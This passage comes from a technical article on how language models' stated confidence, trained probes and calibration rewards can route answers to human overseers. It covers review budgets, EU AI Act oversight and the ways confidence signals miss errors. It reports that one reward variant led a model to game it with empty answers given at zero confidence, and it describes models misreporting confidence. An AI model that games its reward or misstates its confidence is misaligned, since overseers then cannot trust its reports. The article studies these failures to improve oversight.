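The points attached to the middle ratings determine whether the scale rewards using them honestly, but The Decoder does not list those points. Suppose a right answer gains as many points as a wrong answer loses at each rating, for example 5 points at a rating of 2 and 10 at a rating of 4. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then average 1 point from a rating of 2 and 2 points from a rating of 4. At any chance above 50%, the highest rating has the highest expected score, and below 50%, "I don't know" does. A model that maximised its score would never use a middle rating, so the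 five-level scale would shrink to two options.

Middle ratings become worthwhile only if losses rise faster than gains. If an answer at the highest rating earned 10 points when right and lost 25 when wrong, while a middle rating still staked 5 points either way, the highest rating would pay only above 80%:

$$10p - 25(1-p) > 5p - 5(1-p) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 0.8$$

A model with a 60% chance of being right would then do best with the middle rating. Scoring rules that always make the truthful report the best one are called proper, and developers can use them in training. In a test, the scoring always affects the ranking, but it affects a model's answers only if the prompt explains it or the developer has trained the model on something similar.

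The lab reports that several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. When a right answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses, withholding a group of equally confident answers improves the score only if more than half of them are wrong. These models therefore gave many answers at confidence levels where they were wrong more than half the time.

### Where stated confidence helps and where it fails

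*Does Confidence-Gating Work?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum with an accompanying paper, tested the escalation rule in several subjects at once. It covers 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four sets of tasks:

- GSM8K, school mathematics problems in words;
- MMLU, multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects;
- TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions;
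- SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software projects.

The signal was each model's stated confidence in its own decision. It was useful on the structured question-answering tasks but had little value on software repair. The study also compared it with answer agreement, but that comparison was exploratory and covered only 110 decisions.

This small study tested models well behind the current ones. Its author trusts the difference between subjects more than the exact figures, which may not hold for other models or tasks. That caution is justified, because the number of errors limits such a study more than the number of decisions does. If the decisions were spread evenly, each model made about 250 on each set of tasks, and a model that is right 95% of the time would make only 12 or 13 errors for the confidence signal to detect. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) ran into this limit in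 an experiment on correcting a model's answers. On one test set, the correction method could fix at most four errors, but the statistical test needed six to register any effect.

A much larger sample supports the result for questions, though it comes from a funding proposal by the maker of a tool that uses such signals. Manifund's *A benchmark for whether AI agent actions can be gated* reports an AUROC of 0.71 for 321,105 answers from 15 chat models. Individual models ranged from 0.57 for Mixtral, little better than chance, to 0.83 for GPT-4o. According to the proposal, these tests measure factual knowledge, whereas the decisions that need checking are about actions such as sending an email or moving money.

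Newer models show the same weakness on software tasks. Kaddour and colleagues found that coding agents greatly overestimated their finished repairs. When the agents reviewed those repairs, the AUROCs were 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. One of their examples, a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, suggests why software is harder. Before any code existed, an agent gave a 45% chance of success because the repair depended on the exact name of a setting that it could not look up. After another agent had written a tidy-looking repair, the estimate rose to 82%. The repair failed, so the earlier doubt was justified.

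In the other example, a one-line repair was supposed to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier. The line looked right to a reviewing agent, which gave the repair an 85% chance of working. A second agent, told to look for bugs, followed the data further and found that another function would still leave the identifier out of the result. It put the chance at 25%, and the repair failed.

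A factual answer is usually short and can be judged on its own. A code repair can look correct but fail because of code elsewhere in the project, so a reviewer who judges repairs by how they look will be confident in many that don't work.

Even the success rates behind these comparisons may be too high, because the benchmarks count a repair as correct if it passes a set of tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The agents that wrote those repairs dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human developer would. An overseer who wants usable code would therefore find more errors than the tests detect.

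### How many errors a review budget catches

An overseer has a review budget, the number of cases they have time to check. Its value depends on how many errors are among the cases the signal selects. Suppose a system gives $N$ answers, a share $a$ of them right, and the overseer accepts every answer above some confidence threshold. Let $r$ be the share of right answers that pass the threshold (the recall), and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are right (the precision). Then

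$$\text{accepted} = \frac{r\,a\,N}{q}, \qquad \text{errors accepted} = (1-q)\times\text{accepted}$$

All the other answers go to the overseer.

The figures for this calculation come from Alves and Vermeersch (2026), *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. They tested a Google model with 2 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on 10,705 questions. For nearly all of these, the model was given a passage containing the answer. They compared the model's stated confidence with a probe they had trained on graded answers from the same sets of questions. The table converts their rounded results, at a threshold of 0.5, to counts per 1,000 answers.

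| Per 1,000 answers | Stated confidence | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in total | 200 | 190 |
| Accepted without review | 976 | 648 |
| Errors among those | 176 | 32 |
| Sent to the overseer | 24 | 352 |
| Errors among those | 24 | 158 |

When the model reported low confidence, it was almost always wrong, so the overseer spent hardly any time reviewing correct answers. But it reported low confidence on only about one in eight of its errors. The overseer didn't see the other errors, or nearly any of the correct answers.

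An overseer with time for 352 reviews can't solve this by raising the threshold. The stated confidence took only eight values over all 10,705 answers, and apart from the few low ones, those values hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. The overseer would do about as well to check the 24 flagged answers and pick the other 328 at random. That would find about 83 errors and miss 117, compared with 32 missed using the probe.

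Stated confidence does much better than the probe on the usual measure of calibration, though, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07 against the probe's 0.22. Its ECE is low because it stays near the model's overall accuracy, much like the signal that is always 81%. A developer who chose between the two by ECE would pick stated confidence, which lets through more than five times as many errors.

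Larger models can have this problem too. In Dai and Wang's tests, 21% of the answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro rated "100" were wrong. An overseer who reviewed only the answers rated below "100" would check 320 of every 1,000 answers and miss about 143 errors among the rest.

### The same calculation for software repairs

In experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, 65 of 100 repairs by GPT-5.2-Codex failed. An overseer with time to review 30 of them would find 19 or 20 failures by picking at random. Picking the 30 with the lowest confidence would find only about 22, given an AUROC of 0.58 and assuming that the ratings of good and bad repairs follow bell curves of equal width. Even with a perfect signal, the overseer would find 30 failures and miss 35. When most outputs are wrong, reviewing a small share of them isn't enough, however good the confidence signal is, so the overseer needs either a better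 agent or time to review nearly everything.

A fixed threshold has a similar problem. Across all three models, 72% of failed repairs received a rating of 0.7 or higher, so a rule that escalated everything below 0.7 would send only 28% of failures to the overseer and accept the rest.

An instruction to look for bugs before giving the rating reduced the share of failures that would not reach the overseer from 72% to 45%. Rating a repair this way cost $0.52 instead of $0.23. It is unclear how much of the improvement would remain if the overseer reviewed a fixed number of repairs. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell by about 12 points on failed repairs and 11 points on successful ones, so the overseer would receive more of both. Raising the threshold would have the same effect. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidence fell further on failures than on successes, which would be a real gain,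 but with 100 tasks per model the difference could be due to chance.

Confidence ratings taken during a run could save an overseer time by letting them step in before the agent finishes. Kaddour and colleagues also asked for ratings after a quarter, half and three quarters of each run. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, and it dropped in 97% of runs. The drop did not indicate failure, since it averaged 46 points in successful runs and 38 points in failed ones. A rule that escalated whenever confidence fell below 50% would therefore select cases mainly by how much of the run was complete. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Claude at the last two checks, with an AUROC of 0.64, but three quarters of the way through it still predicted success in 67% of tasks and succeeded in 22%.

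These calculations also assume that a human who receives a wrong output will recognise and correct it. This is plausible for the radiology cases, since the specialists outscored every model, but less obvious elsewhere. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* assembled 1,886 questions on which GPT-5-mini was about 19 percentage points more accurate than people without special knowledge. Passing cases to such people can still help, but only if they are more accurate than the model on its low-confidence cases. If the model is right on half of those cases, every 100 escalations add ten right answers when people are right on 60% of them, and lose ten when people are right on 40%.

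*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the capacity for human review doesn't grow when agents write more code. If the agents' output doubles and the overseer's time stays the same, the share of repairs that anyone checks falls from 30% to 15%, and the quality of the confidence signal matters more.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

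- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The article doesn't mention confidence scores or escalation thresholds. A developer may use them to meet these requirements, but would have to show that they work for its particular system. The software repair results show how this design could fall short. An overseer who sees only the low-confidence cases may never look at most of the wrong outputs, even with the power to override any of them.

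Article 14 does specify one kind of output that people must check. When a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, whatever confidence the system reports. There are some exceptions for policing and border control.

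## Training a language model to state how sure it is

The standard way of training reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, doesn't reward them for reporting their confidence accurately. The model attempts each problem many times, a program compares each answer with the known solution, and reinforcement learning makes the rewarded responses more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore gets 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" gets 0, so guessing is always the better strategy.

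In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues at MIT gave a model ordinary training on a question-answering task. The model then gave almost every answer a confidence between 90% and 100%, although it was right only 63% of the time. Asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, it named the wrong scientist with 100% confidence. A copy trained with a different reward also named the wrong person, but with 25% confidence.

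### A reward that includes the confidence

The different reward is the basis of Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer therefore earns $1-(1-q)^2 = 2q - q^2$, and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has a true chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

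$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p(2q - q^2) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

In the last form, the squared gap is never negative, so the expected reward is highest when the model reports $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
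|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The first and last rows work like the radiology test's scoring, but here losses rise faster than gains. Raising the stated confidence from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.15 to the reward for a right answer and 0.45 to the penalty for a wrong one, so the middle of the scale is worth using. If the model could instead give an answer with a 40% chance of being right, its expected score would be at most 0.16.

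However, RLCR gives a model less reason to improve on questions it nearly always gets wrong. Raising the chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the highest expected reward, compared with 0.10 under the ordinary scheme. Raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17.

The reward needs both terms. With the Brier term alone, the best expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, which is zero both when an answer is certain to be right and when it is certain to be wrong. A model can easily produce an answer that is certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model that already answered well, it began to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated with an accuracy of zero.

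Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is proper, but its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. If it replaces the Brier term, the best expected reward for a genuine attempt is negative whenever $p$ is between 0 and about 65%, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns more reward. Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a small game in which the model had to predict the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. With the logarithmic score, the model nearly always gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the Brier score, it kept guessing, was right 34% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version did not collapse and was only slightly worse than RLCR.

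### Results on familiar and new tasks

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Damani and colleagues trained one set of copies on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They trained other copies on 15,000 mathematics problems. Each cell in the table gives accuracy followed by ECE.

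| Training and test | Before training | Ordinary reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six new tasks | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Mathematics, tested on five new tasks | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

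On familiar tasks, RLCR removed most of the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. On new tasks, training with the ordinary reward made calibration worse, while RLCR roughly halved the error the model had before training.

The improvement in discrimination was smaller. RLCR's AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.69, compared with 0.50 under the ordinary reward. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but stating 62% confidence for every answer would have scored about 0.235. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering inflated average confidence, and only a little from telling right answers from wrong ones. On mathematics, a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier that rated the ordinary model's answers had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with RLCR's 0.67. Both had an ECE of 0.10, but an overseer would have to train and run a second large model to use the classifier.

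The averages for new tasks also hide large errors in opposite directions. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the RLCR model from the HotpotQA experiment was right 91% of the time but had an ECE of 0.30. With so few wrong answers, most of that error must be underconfidence. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, the model was right only 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34, most of which must be overconfidence. In both cases its stated confidence was too close to the middle of the scale. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system handles in use and those used to fit its confidence signal. An overseer who accepted answers above 60% would review many correct answers on the first task, and the same threshold would give quite different results on the second.

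The ordinary model had an ECE of just 0.09 on CommonsenseQA because it was nearly always confident and the questions were easy for it. Its AUROC was 0.50, against 0.73 for RLCR. An overseer who can review only a fixed number of answers would do better with the RLCR model despite its worse calibration, because more of its errors are among the answers it rates lowest.

Under RLCR, the model also writes a short analysis of what might be wrong before it gives a number. This analysis helps, but the reward matters more. On HotpotQA, leaving out the analysis raised RLCR's ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113. Adding the analysis to the ordinary model lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so prompting a model to discuss its doubts, without training it on the reward, will probably bring only a small gain.

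RLCR improves calibration more in some models than in others. On HotpotQA, it reduced ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B. AUROC was 0.58 for both. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its final answer.

### Learning from marked answers

Developers can also train the confidence signal without rewarding the model for better answers. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) had a model answer questions from a collection of tests and a stronger model mark the answers. They then trained the first model to predict whether a given answer was right. Their main experiments used about 20,000 marked examples, but 1,000 were enough to beat the usual methods that need no training. The models, from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families, are now old.

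Kapoor and colleagues compared a probe on the unchanged model with fine-tuning by LoRA, a method that trains a small number of parameters added to the network. The probe can only use the model's existing representation of the question and answer, which LoRA can change. Probes on the unchanged model usually did not generalise well enough. On questions that required a written answer, even the weakest fine-tuned model distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than stronger models that were only prompted for confidence. Fine-tuning also needed a restraint that kept the model's predictions close to the original ones. Adding it reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.30 to 0.11 and hardly changed AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers.

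They also found that a capable model could learn to estimate whether another model's answers were right, without access to that model's internals. Earlier work had suggested that models are best at judging their own answers, which would make confidence a form of self-knowledge. The newer result suggests that much of what this training teaches is more general, such as which questions are hard and which answers look wrong. An overseer of a closed commercial model could therefore train an open model to rate the closed model's answers. But if both models share a mistaken belief, the open model may rate a wrong answer highly.

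If training taught a single general sense of uncertainty, a model that learned to express it one way should be able to express it another way. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, tested this prediction with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. In one task, the model answered a question and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. In the other, it saw two questions and had to pick the one it was more likely to answer correctly.

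The target confidence for each training answer was based on how often answers with the same level of agreement were right across the training questions. For example, if answers with 80% agreement were right 65% of the time, their target confidence would be about 0.65. After training, the model can give its confidence in a single response.

Training on the first task worked well for new questions of the same kind. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04, while accuracy stayed about the same. Training helped less on new subjects. On medical questions, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.75 and ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.18. On questions about common misconceptions, AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73, but ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.18.

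Skill at one task did not reliably transfer to the other. When GPT-4.1-mini was trained only on comparisons, its AUROC for single answers stayed the same or fell slightly on all three new subjects. When it was trained only on single answers, it got no better at picking the question on which its answers agreed more. The one clear exception was on medical questions, where its success at picking the question it would answer correctly rose from 0.66 to 0.74. This suggests that the two skills are not wholly separate.

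Training on single answers and comparisons together helped more than training on single answers alone. On the three new subjects, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC for single answers rose from 0.73 to 0.76, and Llama's rose from 0.70 to 0.74. The combined training also improved GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons but not Llama's. If developers want a model to rate individual answers and also choose which of several cases to send to a human, they should train and test both abilities.

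### Confidence at the end or a warning during reasoning

An overseer can use a single confidence score at the end of a response to decide whether to check the answer, but not to find which step was doubtful. The score also comes too late to change the reasoning. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of score with a warning that the model writes as soon as its reasoning becomes unreliable.

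The first design rewarded a right answer with $2q - q^2$ and a wrong one with $-q^2$, which is the RLCR reward in expanded form. Accuracy on factual questions rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, and ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.05. The share of wrong answers that were what Guo and colleagues call strongly overconfident, with a stated confidence above 0.7, fell from 89% to 4%. The Brier score was 0.166, better than the 0.23 that a constant signal would have scored, so the model had learned to separate right from wrong answers as well as to lower its stated confidence.

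For the second design, they trained the model to write a marker containing the word "uncertain" during its reasoning. The rewards were:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

A response with a chance $p$ of being right receives an average reward of $5p - 2(1-p) = 7p - 2$ without the marker and $3.5p$ with it. If the marker doesn't affect the answer, using it increases the average reward only when $p$ is below 4/7, or about 57%. The marker therefore grades confidence at two levels, and the rewards set the boundary between them. A designer could raise that boundary by increasing the penalty for unmarked errors. An additional penalty discouraged the model from using the marker more than twice.

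After training, the markers appeared throughout the responses, and many therefore came early enough for a program to act on them, for instance by searching for a relevant document. On six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%. Some of that gain may have come from better formatting, because the share of responses ending with an answer in the required form rose from 59% to nearly 100%.

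Guo and colleagues also built a system in which a probe decided whether a marker should trigger a document search. The system sent 576 of 653 wrong answers to the search, compared with 128 of 848 before training. About 83% of the answers it sent were wrong, but if the model was wrong as often as on the six test sets, 71% of randomly chosen answers would have been wrong too.

The two designs changed the model in different ways. To study the first, Guo and colleagues examined which confidence numbers were most probable at each layer just before the model wrote one. In the original model, most of the probability ended up on high numbers whether the answer was right or wrong. After training, the probability shifted towards low numbers for wrong answers, but the model's internal representations changed little. Guo and colleagues conclude that the original model already contained a weak signal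 of its reliability and that training improved how it turned this signal into a number. This fits the earlier evidence from *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that models evaluate an answer while writing it.

Training the marker changed the model more than the first design did. The representations in the later layers moved further from the original ones, and the model's choice of words changed both at the marker and around it. The model seems to have learned a new behaviour during reasoning, whereas the first design mainly corrected how it reported an existing signal. A developer who adds the marker should therefore test the quality of the reasoning again. A system can use both signals, with the marker prompting a search during the task and the final confidence helping the overseer decide whether to accept the result.

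### What a model learns when it predicts its own accuracy

Good results on familiar questions do not show what the trained signal measures. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition When Trained to Predict Their Own Accuracy*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering, how likely they were to get a multiple-choice question right. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The researchers kept the training and test topics separate, so a model might train on surgery and pharmacology and be tested on ophthalmology.

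They compared the predictions with two quantities. The first was accuracy, defined for each question as the probability the model gave to the right option. The second was how concentrated the model's answers were, whichever option it favoured:

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to option $j$. The entropy $H$ is largest when the probabilities are equal, so $C$ is 0 when the model has no preference and 1 when it always picks the same option. $C$ is closely related to answer agreement, but Yax and colleagues could calculate it from the probabilities without drawing repeated samples.

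Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04 on average). After training, the correlation was 0.73. The researchers asked the models to state a number before training but used a probe afterwards, which may explain part of the difference.

The stronger correlation reflected two different signals, concentration and accuracy. On new medical topics, predictions by a version of Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, they correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84). The arithmetic test questions were easy multiplications, and the training set contained easy additions and harder multiplications, so the model had already been trained on very similar questions. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on medical or academic questions, their predictions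 tracked concentration instead.

The same pattern appeared for individual questions. The further a question was from the training data, the more closely the prediction matched concentration rather than accuracy. The model also learned to predict concentration earlier in training. It learned to predict its accuracy on particular topics later, and that learning did not carry over to distant topics. Yax and colleagues compare this later learning to what an outside observer learns by seeing which topics a model does well on. Such an observer can predict the model's results on similar questions but has little basis for doing so when the subject changes.

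Concentration often works as a substitute for accuracy because a competent model usually settles on the right answer. Like answer agreement, it fails when the model settles on a wrong one. Suppose a model gives 97% of its probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its concentration is about 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right, but its accuracy is 97% if that option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

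In the medical results, Qwen3.5-9B was far too confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the success rate of random guessing, although its real accuracy on many questions was close to zero. An overseer who reviewed only low-confidence answers would see the questions on which the model's answers varied, but would miss these consistent errors.

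Yax and colleagues attribute the problem to training text, which contains false claims as well as true ones. A model can learn both equally firmly, and a false belief can then produce the same internal signal as a true one, so the model has no basis for rating it lower. The training targets used by Steyvers and colleagues have this weakness, because a wrong answer that appears in every sample receives the same high target as a right one. Yax and colleagues used true accuracy as the target, but their models still relied on concentration when the topic was unfamiliar.

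The models in this experiment were small and answered without writing out their reasoning, so models that reason at length might detect more of their errors. The frequency of consistent errors also depends on the model and the questions. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* that all the extra samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight, which are too few errors to give a general rate.

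Training on more answers marked right or wrong from the overseer's own field should help with familiar topics, because the model learns where it tends to be wrong, but these answers cannot cover every new question. To catch a mistake that the model states with high confidence on an unfamiliar topic, the overseer needs evidence from outside the model, such as a source document, a test of the result or a person who knows the subject.

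## A forecasting model's internal and stated confidence compared

An overseer who has to act before a forecast's outcome is known depends on the reported confidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, researchers at Goodfire and Eternis compare the probability a model states with the reading of a probe on its activations for the same forecasts. They conclude that the model's overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". The probe was better calibrated than the stated probability, but it ranked the forecasts no better, which weakens that conclusion.

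### The model, the questions and the probe

Eternis made Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, by training the open model Qwen3-8B further with reinforcement learning. The test questions come from OpenForesight, a public collection of questions about events in the news. One asks where a rapper charged with a terror offence will have his first court hearing, and the answer is Westminster Magistrates' Court. Most of the test prompts include passages from five news articles. On two sets of questions from the collection, the model was right about 90% of the time when the passages contained the answer and about 30% of the time when they didn't.

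The prompt asks for a short answer and a probability, and explains how the model will be scored. A right answer with probability $p$ earns $-(1-p)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-1-p^2$. This is the RLCR reward minus 1, so the model again gets the highest expected score by giving its honest probability. Even so, the model's high probabilities were much too high.

The main test has 302 questions with ten responses each, or 3,020 in total. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the outcome. The ten responses to a question concern the same event, so the results are less precise than they would be with 3,020 forecasts of different events.

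To train the probe, the researchers took one response to each training question and had it marked right or wrong in the same way. They ran the prompt and response through the model, whose own parameters stayed fixed, and recorded the activations at layer 21 of 36. These form a table $X$ with one row for each of the $N$ tokens. The probe condenses the table with a method called covariance pooling:

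$$\phi(X) = \frac{1}{N}(XL)^{\top}(XR)$$

The matrices $L$ and $R$ each reduce a token's activations to 64 numbers. Each entry in the resulting 64 × 64 table measures how strongly two of these numbers rise and fall together over the text, information that a plain average of the activations would lose. The probe adds up the 4,096 entries with learned weights, adds a constant, and converts the total $z$ into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

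Training adjusts $L$, $R$, the weights and the constant to reduce a penalty of $-\ln p$ for each right answer and $-\ln(1-p)$ for each wrong one. For a wrong answer, a reading of 0.95 gives a penalty of 3.0, and a reading of 0.6 gives 0.9. This is the logarithmic score from Damani and colleagues' small game, but a probe can't exploit the score because the probe has no influence on the answer. The researchers set aside a tenth of the training questions and kept the version of the probe with the lowest penalty on those questions.

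The researchers tested 756 probes, combining three ways of condensing the activations with 36 layers and seven points in the response. They chose layer 21 using the same 3,020 test responses as the main result, which may slightly overstate the probe's performance. This probably doesn't explain the probe's better calibration, because the advantage was even larger with two other models, for which they chose the probe using separate questions. With GLM-4.7-Flash, ECE was 0.054 for the probe and 0.287 for stated confidence. With GLM-4.5-Air, it was 0.102 for the probe and 0.255 for stated confidence.

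### Equal ranking, unequal calibration

| Measure | Stated probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, main test | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| ECE, main test | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| ECE, Sky Sports questions | 0.089 | 0.064 |
| ECE, Al Jazeera questions | 0.178 | 0.140 |

The model's stated probabilities were close to the observed frequencies below 0.5, but higher ones were not. Forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 came true 44% of the time. An overseer who acted on every forecast stated at 0.75 would be wrong more often than right. The probe's readings were close to the observed frequencies over the whole range.

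Because the two signals have almost equal AUROCs, an overseer who checks the 500 least certain forecasts would probably find about as many errors with either one. The probe helps when the overseer uses the number itself, for example to act only on forecasts with at least an 80% chance of being right.

### Relabelling the stated numbers

An overseer can also correct the stated probabilities without access to the model's internals, by relabelling them. The overseer collects past forecasts with known outcomes, finds how often those at each stated level came true, and replaces the level with that frequency. Here 0.93 would become 0.70 and 0.75 would become 0.44.

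Temperature scaling is one of the simplest relabelling methods. It divides the log-odds of every stated probability $p$ by the same number $T$:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The analyst chooses the $T$ that makes the new probabilities $p'$ fit the known outcomes best. Values of $T$ above 1 pull every probability towards 0.5 without changing their order or the AUROC.

Temperature scaling would not be enough for these forecasts. With $T = 3$, 0.93 correctly becomes 0.70, but 0.75 becomes 0.59 when it should become 0.44. No value of $T$ can lower it that far, because forecasts above 0.5 always stay above 0.5. Platt scaling also shifts the log-odds by a constant, so it can move a forecast from above 0.5 to below it. But a Platt curve through both points would turn a stated 0.3, which was roughly right, into 0.16. Isotonic regression is a better choice, since it allows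 any mapping that never reverses the order of the forecasts. It needs more past forecasts, and it can merge neighbouring levels into ties, which may change AUROC slightly.

The researchers did not test relabelled forecasts. On new questions of the same kind, relabelling would probably remove most of the difference in ECE, since it corrects the error that ECE measures. The original comparison was also uneven, because the probe had learned from thousands of marked answers while the stated probabilities had received no similar adjustment.

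The same study compared a probe with relabelled confidence in mathematics. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with a method that rewards calibrated stated confidence, then tested it on 580 responses to competition problems. After isotonic regression, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best other signal, the token probability of the whole response. For the original Qwen3-8B, relabelling left token probability poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.270 on these problems against the probe's 0.083.

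The claim that the forecasting model contains better confidence information than it states could mean that its internal signal is better at ranking forecasts by how likely they are to be right, or that it gives more accurate percentages. The main result doesn't support the first reading, because the stated probabilities separated right from wrong forecasts as well as the probe did. The two signals might still misjudge different forecasts, so that combining them would work better than using either alone, but equal AUROCs can't show this. The probe's percentages were accurate, but that may be because it was trained on answers marked right or wrong, so they don't show that the model already contained an accurate percentage and didn't report it.

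GLM-4.5-Air provides better evidence for the claim. Its probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence. Relabelling the stated confidence levels can't close this gap, because AUROC measures ranking. The gap remained when the researchers excluded responses whose reasoning had already mentioned a probability, which the probe could have picked up. A similar check on GLM-4.7-Flash left 423 responses, and the difference among them could be due to chance.

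Even a better ranking isn't necessarily evidence of self-knowledge, because the probe may have learned only which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, as Yax and colleagues' outside observer could. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes work by Miao and Ungar that gives some evidence for two separate internal signals. They found that the signals for whether an answer is right and for the confidence the model states lie in orthogonal directions among the activations. Readings along orthogonal directions can still be correlated, so this doesn't show how much information is missing from the stated number.

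### Probes on unfamiliar material

The probe was still better calibrated than stated confidence on questions from Sky Sports and Al Jazeera, but its ECE on Al Jazeera was 0.140, more than three times its error on the main test. An overseer would see percentages that were off by 14 points on average. Stated confidence was not a safe substitute because its AUROC fell to 0.587, not far above chance. The Sky Sports prompts and some of the Al Jazeera prompts also contained no news articles, so the format changed along with the subject. Relabelling with frequencies from past questions could also give miscalibrated percentages when the questions change.

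Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, measured this decline with over 2,000 probes. Their score is based on how much the quality of the remaining answers improves when the lowest-confidence answers are discarded. A score of 0 means the result is no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 means the answers are discarded in a perfect order. The table gives average scores for one of the more robust designs, a small neural network that reads a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

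| Training data for the probe | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training questions | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| A range of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

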